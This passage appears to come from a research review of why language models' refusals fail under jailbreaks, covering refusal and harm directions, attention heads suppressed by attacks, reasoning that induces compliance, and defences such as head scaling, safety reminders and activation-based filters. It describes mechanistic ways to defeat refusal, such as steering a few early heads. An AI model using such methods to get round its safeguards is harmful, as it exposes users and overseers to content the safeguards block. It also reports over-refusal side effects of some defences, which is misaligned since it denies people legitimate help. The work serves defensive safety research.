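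Yamaguchi and colleagues also found that removing the refusal direction increased compliance less reliably in these reasoning models than in ordinary chat models. Removing it also typically lowered scores on harmless reasoning tests by a relative 5 to 30 percent. The refusal component may therefore be a less complete measure in reasoning models than the clear result for Qwen3-14B suggests.

Part of the refusal signal seems to be in the reasoning text itself. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) used 100 harmful requests that a small DeepSeek reasoning model normally refused. They pushed the model's activations away from refusal and varied what happened to its reasoning.

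| Activations | Reasoning | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Pushed away from refusal | Original | 39% |
| Pushed away from refusal | None | 70% |
| Pushed away from refusal | Written afresh during the push | 94% |
| Normal | Text written during the earlier push | 48% |

The original reasoning protected the model, since the model complied more often without it. Reasoning written during the push made the model comply with almost half the requests even after the researchers stopped pushing.

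This suggests another explanation for refusal dilution. A model that has spent thousands of tokens reasoning about a puzzle has produced no arguments for refusing, so it lacks the support that reasoning about the request would normally provide. The refusal signal would then be weak because the model had not yet built it up, even if the request had kept its full share of attention. Researchers could test this by holding length and attention share constant and varying only whether the reasoning discusses the request.

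## Interventions on attention heads, reminders and filters

Zhao and colleagues found that long reasoning lowers the refusal component, but we can't tell from this whether the model failed to detect the harm in the request or detected it and answered anyway. Only a model that fails to detect the harm resembles a drinker who never thinks of being arrested.

### Whether a jailbroken model still registers harm

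*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides the main evidence that models encode harm and refusal separately. When a model answered a harmful request, its activations at the last token of the user's instruction resembled those for other harmful requests. At the last token of the whole prompt, a few formatting markers later, they resembled those for the harmless requests that it answered. Some jailbreaks suppress only the refusal signal.

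To check that the two signals do different things, Jiachen Zhao and colleagues asked the model whether each of a set of harmless requests could cause harm. Pushing its activations along the harm direction changed the answer from no to yes, while pushing along the refusal direction mostly left it at no. In an online discussion of the paper, a reader objected that saying "no" is an answer, not a refusal to answer. The respondent conceded that the refusal direction may mainly make a model produce the words it uses when refusing. The refusal component may therefore be a shallower measure than its name suggests.

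Some jailbreaks suppress the harm signal. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, measured the harm and refusal signals in Llama 3.1 8B under three attacks. A persona suppressed only the refusal signal, while disguising the request as code suppressed both. Rewriting the request suppressed the harm signal but left the refusal signal active, and the model still complied, which is another reason not to rely on the refusal signal alone. The harm signal returned once the model began its reply, though more weakly for the code disguise. This is not very surprising, since the model's own text contained the harmful material by then.

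Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, looked for the attention heads behind these signals. They traced the refusal direction back from a middle layer to score how far each head's output pushed the model towards refusal. They compared scores for harmless requests, for harmful requests that the model refused, and for the same harmful requests inside successful jailbreaks. About 10,000 attack samples yielded only 378 such pairs of refused and jailbroken requests for Llama 2 and 176 for Llama 3. They counted a head as sensitive to harm if its scores for harmful and harmless requests overlapped by less than half, and as changed by the attack if its scores for harmful requests with and without the jailbreak overlapped by less than half.

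| Attention heads | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Examined | 480 | 416 |
| Sensitive to harm, stable under attack | 43 | 80 |
| Sensitive to harm, suppressed under attack | 20 | 21 |
| Sensitive to harm, more active under attack | 19 | 17 |

Most of the suppressed heads were in the first four layers, and most of the more active ones were in later layers. To test whether suppression matters, the researchers pushed the output of eight suppressed heads away from refusal while the models read plain harmful requests. Compliance rose from about zero to 82 percent in Llama 2 and 95 percent in Llama 3. When they intervened on about 20 random heads instead, compliance reached only 10 and 4 percent. Suppressing a few early heads is therefore enough to defeat refusal, though real jailbreaks may also work in other ways.

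Yin, Han and Li also divided each head's score between the request's tokens and the attack's. The request contributed about equally to the scores of both kinds of changed head, while the attack text lowered the scores of one kind by about 1.5 standard deviations and raised those of the other by about as much. As with the optimised strings that Ben-Tov and colleagues studied, the attack text seems to have had an effect beyond any attention it drew away from the request.

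Attention heads that become more active under attack may be responding to the attack's wording instead of the harm, and the head analysis included no harmless requests in the same wording to rule this out. The surviving signal was also weaker than it was without the attack. By the study's figures, average head activity in the middle layers fell 44 percent in Llama 2 and 28 percent in Llama 3.

If a model registers harm and complies anyway, its failure looks more like weak control than like a missed cue. The model computes the harm signal afresh from each request, which is closer to noticing a cue than to having a fact stored in memory, as the insulted man in the bar has the fact that punches lead to arrests. One could still object that the rest of the model may not use the signal, since researchers can often read unused information from activations.

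Results from long contexts are similar. According to *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, models can often piece together a harmful aim from scattered fragments and then fulfil it. Moving the fragments between the start, middle and end of the context barely changed how often GPT-OSS-120B responded safely. If the model had overlooked the fragments, their position would probably have mattered more.

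A harm signal might still disappear under distraction in particular, because none of these results isolate the effect of distraction. Chua and colleagues used attacks that did not rely on length or a second task. Yin, Han and Li included many-shot jailbreaking but pooled it with other attacks.

### How refusal is spread over heads

If refusal depended on only a few attention heads, a long prompt could weaken it without affecting much else. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether it does, using 50 harmful requests. For each request, the researchers ranked the heads by the size of their output along the refusal direction and switched off the highest-ranked ones. Harmful replies increased substantially after they switched off a moderate number. In one example, Llama 3 gave a detailed harmful answer with 50 of its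 1,024 heads switched off. In Llama 2, several heads ranked near the top for every request.

The researchers then added up the scores of the eight most influential heads in Llama 2. The total fell under every attack they tried, but different attacks weakened different heads. One attack nearly eliminated the contribution of one important head while increasing another's. A general shortage of attention should affect the most vulnerable heads first, regardless of the attack's content, so this variety suggests that the content matters too. However, the scores ignore sign, so they don't distinguish heads that reduce refusal from heads that support it.

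The two studies also disagree on where the important heads are. Huang and colleagues found them mainly in the middle and upper layers, while Yin, Han and Li found suppressed heads mostly in the earliest layers. One method picks heads with a large output and the other picks heads whose output changes under attack, so they may identify different parts of the same process. Removing heads to test their importance can also miss some that matter. *Attention Is Where You Attack* (Srivastava and Panda, 2026) found that some heads tolerate removal but are sensitive to misdirected attention.

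Huang and colleagues trained models to refuse harmful instructions with a random half of their attention heads switched off, so that refusal would not depend on a small group of heads. They used 256 harmful instructions for this, and also trained the models on ordinary instructions with every head active to preserve other abilities. Before this training, four attacks produced harmful replies 38 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the model. Afterwards, the rate was 2 percent or less in three models and between 0.7 and 21 percent in the fourth, Qwen2. No score on seven standard tests fell by more than 2.5 percentage points, and refusals of harmless requests hardly changed.

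When the researchers switched heads off again, harmful replies increased much more slowly than before, so the training seems to have spread refusal across more heads. It is less clear that this spread stopped the attacks, because the main results compare the trained models with the originals, not with models given the same extra safety training with all heads active. If the spread helped, the trained models should also be harder to distract, since a long prompt would have to weaken many heads at once. The evaluation did not test this, because its attacks searched automatically for effective wording.

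### Scaling heads and linking harm to refusal

Another defence leaves the model's parameters unchanged and adjusts how much selected heads contribute. *AttentionSwitch* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the whole output of 20 percent of the heads by learned factors. Each factor depends on the head's own query vector, so the same head can count for more in one prompt and less in another. The method learns the factors and the choice of heads together, from as few as 30 examples. The paper compares it with ordinary safety fine-tuning and with ASGuard, an earlier defence that picks heads first and then scales them by fixed amounts. The table shows the results with 30 examples, averaged over five models.

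| Defence | Harmful prompts refused | Ordinary requests answered | Harmless but alarming requests refused | General knowledge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2% | 99.1% | 8.6% | 57.7 |
| AttentionSwitch | 96.6% | 97.7% | 10.1% | 57.7 |
| ASGuard | 79.5% | 97.8% | 11.7% | 57.5 |
| Safety fine-tuning | 96.1% | 24.6% | 81.6% | 32.4 |

Fine-tuning on so few examples mostly taught the models to refuse everything, which shows why a defence's success rate against attacks means little by itself. AttentionSwitch kept most of its advantage when attackers optimised against the defended model, refusing 85 percent of those attacks compared with 59 percent for models with no defence.

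Unlike attention sharpening, scaling a selected head does not change where it attends. The method restored refusal without directly moving attention back to the request, although later layers may have attended differently as a result. This is easier to explain if the model still held information about the harm but gave it too little influence. However, scaling can also weaken heads that favour compliance, which could restore refusal even if other heads had lost information about the request.

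When Obidov and colleagues used fixed scaling factors instead of ones that varied with the prompt, refusals of harmful prompts fell from 96.6 to 82.9 percent. Scaling every head also worked less well than scaling a fifth of them. These results suggest that the problem was not a uniform loss of strength that could be corrected by turning up the same heads every time.

Chua and colleagues acted on the weak-control explanation more directly by fine-tuning models so that harmful requests would activate the harm and refusal directions together, both at the end of the prompt and early in the reply. This cut average attack success by a factor of about 4.7 in Llama 3.1 8B and in Qwen2.5 7B, without making the models refuse more harmless requests. One would expect this result if jailbreaks exploit a weak connection between recognising harm and refusing. However, the training also included explicit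 examples of refusal, which may account for part of the improvement.

### Safety reminders

The reversal prediction is that a salient safety reminder should make a distracted model refuse more often than an undistracted one. Experiments with safety reminders come closest to testing this.

Kim, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?*, tested reminders on reasoning models. Their method inserts one reminder at a point in the reasoning where the model is nearly certain of its next token, which they interpret as a sign of commitment. They compared this with inserting reminders at fixed positions in DeepSeek-R1 7B.

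| Position of reminder | Safe replies to harmful requests | Harmless requests refused | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 4.4% | 88.4% |
| Prompt | 86% | 29.2% | 63.2% |
| Reasoning, fixed | 100% | 31.6% | 79.6% |
| Answer | 99% | 23.6% | 74.4% |
| Reasoning, timed | 90% | 19.2% | 86.2% |

Fixed reminders worked better when they came after the prompt, as expected if more recent text has more influence. All of them also increased refusals of harmless requests, so they made the model more cautious in general, not just better at responding to real harm. *SoK* (2026), a comparison of jailbreak defences, found the same side effect in Llama 3.1 8B. With a reminder, nine attacks had an average success rate of 6.4 percent, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 8 to 22 percent.

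Kim, Jin and colleagues also tried the timed reminder on requests nested inside fiction. This comes closest to varying distraction and a reminder together.

| | No reminder | Timed reminder |
|---|---|---|
| **Plain request** | 52% refused, 53% safe | 82% refused, 90% safe |
| **Nested fiction** | 8% refused, 62% safe | 87% refused, 97% safe |

The reminder raised the refusal rate by 30 percentage points for plain requests and by 79 points under nested fiction. With the reminder, the model refused slightly more often under nested fiction than for plain requests, which is the direction the reversal prediction requires, but the difference is five requests in a hundred, well within chance. The refusal rate was almost the same, 86 percent, under an automatically evolved attack with no nested fiction, so there is little reason to attribute the difference to the nesting.

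Nesting also changes things other than load. Without a reminder (left-hand column), nesting cut refusals from 52 to 8 percent, yet the share of safe replies rose, presumably because the model wrote a lot of harmless fiction. The model refused less often, but it is doubtful that it had become less restrained about producing harmful content.

Results from long prompts are evidence against a reversal. *PANDAS* (2025) reports that a fixed reminder becomes less effective as the number of examples in a many-shot jailbreak grows. Dilution predicts this, but the added examples also teach the model to comply, which could explain the same result. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) instead proposes placing one example of a refusal at the end, after the harmful examples, so that it is the most recent cue.

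Studies of agents provide evidence on salience without added load. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), most of the agents tested took fewer unsafe actions when given explicit safety warnings, though the effect varied by model and kind of risk. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen, in tasks where a fact about someone, such as a pregnancy, could make a requested action harmful. A warning about this usually worked when it was in the user's instruction, but often failed when the same sentence was only on the screen. The study also had the user quote the on-screen sentence word for word, to separate the effect of where the warning appeared from the effect of who gave it. This may not fully separate them, because a user who passes on a warning may also be signalling concern.

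*SEAM* included a control condition in which the on-screen constraint had nothing to do with safety. A DeepSeek agent violated that constraint 100 percent of the time without reasoning and 93 percent with reasoning. When safety was at stake, it took the harmful action 82 percent of the time without reasoning and 53 percent with reasoning. The agent was therefore bad at applying anything it read on the screen, though somewhat better when safety was at stake. This looks more like a cue having too little influence than a specific failure of restraint. Yet in a minority of the harmful runs, the agent mentioned the warning in its report after acting against it, so it had not always missed the cue.

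Repeating the request itself is another way to raise salience. Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026), in *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, gave 11 models harmful requests about images, with and without tools for tasks such as zooming in or reading text. Tools raised the rate of failed refusals by an average of 5.7 percentage points. Failures were more common after more tool calls, but this may partly be because a model that decides early to refuse has no reason to keep calling tools.

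A fake zoom tool that returned the original image produced almost the same failure rate as a real one (34.2 against 34.0 percent), so what the tool showed was not the main cause of the failures. When Takehi and colleagues repeated the original request and image just before the final answer, without adding a safety warning, failures fell by an average of 7.6 percent. On a simple salience account, repeating the request should strengthen the cue to act as well as the cue to refuse. The result fits refusal dilution better, since a fresh copy of the request could lift a weak refusal signal back over its threshold. Inserting a harmless passage at the same point would test whether the repetition or just the interruption reduced failures.

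None of these studies varied load and the salience of a safety reminder independently. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* comes close to the design needed, but it tested formatting rules. One condition added work and left the rule embedded in its original task. Another put the rule under a prominent heading and repeated the reminder at the end, but it also dropped the original task, so it changed the workload as well as the salience. The reversal prediction remains untested for refusal in language models.

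### What separate filters show

A filter checks a request or reply for harm without having to answer the request. If a separate model catches a harmful request that the answering model did not refuse, the harm was detectable in the text. The answering model may still have failed to detect it, because the filter may be better trained for the job. A filter that reads the answering model's own activations gives better evidence of whether that model detected the harm, since it can only use what the model has computed.

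Yin, Han and Li built a filter of this second kind from attention heads and other model components that respond differently to harmful and harmless requests. The filter needs no further training. They tested it on ten sets of requests and scored it from 0 to 1, with missed harm and false alarms both lowering the score. They compared it with a baseline that labels a request harmful only if the model refuses it.

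| Model | Own refusals | Filter reading its activations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 0.470 | 0.853 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.506 | 0.860 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.664 | 0.752 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.797 | 0.888 |

The best separate filter, WildGuard, scored 0.880, and two versions of Llama Guard scored 0.599 and 0.666. The models evidently computed a lot of information about harm that their refusals did not reflect. The gap probably overstates how often they failed to use this information, because a model can respond safely to a harmful request without refusing, and this comparison counts that as a miss.

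Jiachen Zhao and colleagues reached a similar result with a filter based on the harm signal in the answering model's activations at the end of the instruction. It correctly classified 75 percent of persuasion jailbreaks against Qwen2, compared with 17.8 percent for Llama Guard 3, a dedicated filter that works from the text. The signal also remained largely unchanged after malicious fine-tuning had taught the model to comply, as one would again expect if the model still recognizes harm but control over its response fails.

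The answering model can also do the filtering. In *SoK*, the nine attacks succeeded 17.8 percent of the time on average when Llama 3.1 8B used self-evaluation. This was higher than with a reminder, but the model refused only 5.2 percent of harmless requests. A useful experiment on distraction would give one model the same long or divided prompt twice, once to carry out and once only to judge. If the model judged the prompt harmful but still complied, the amount of text could not have hidden the harm, and the demands of answering would be the more likely cause of its compliance.

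Such a test needs harmless prompts of the same length and layout, because a filter can stop attacks without recognising harm. Prompt Guard, a separate filter in the same comparison, stopped all nine attacks but also blocked every harmless request.
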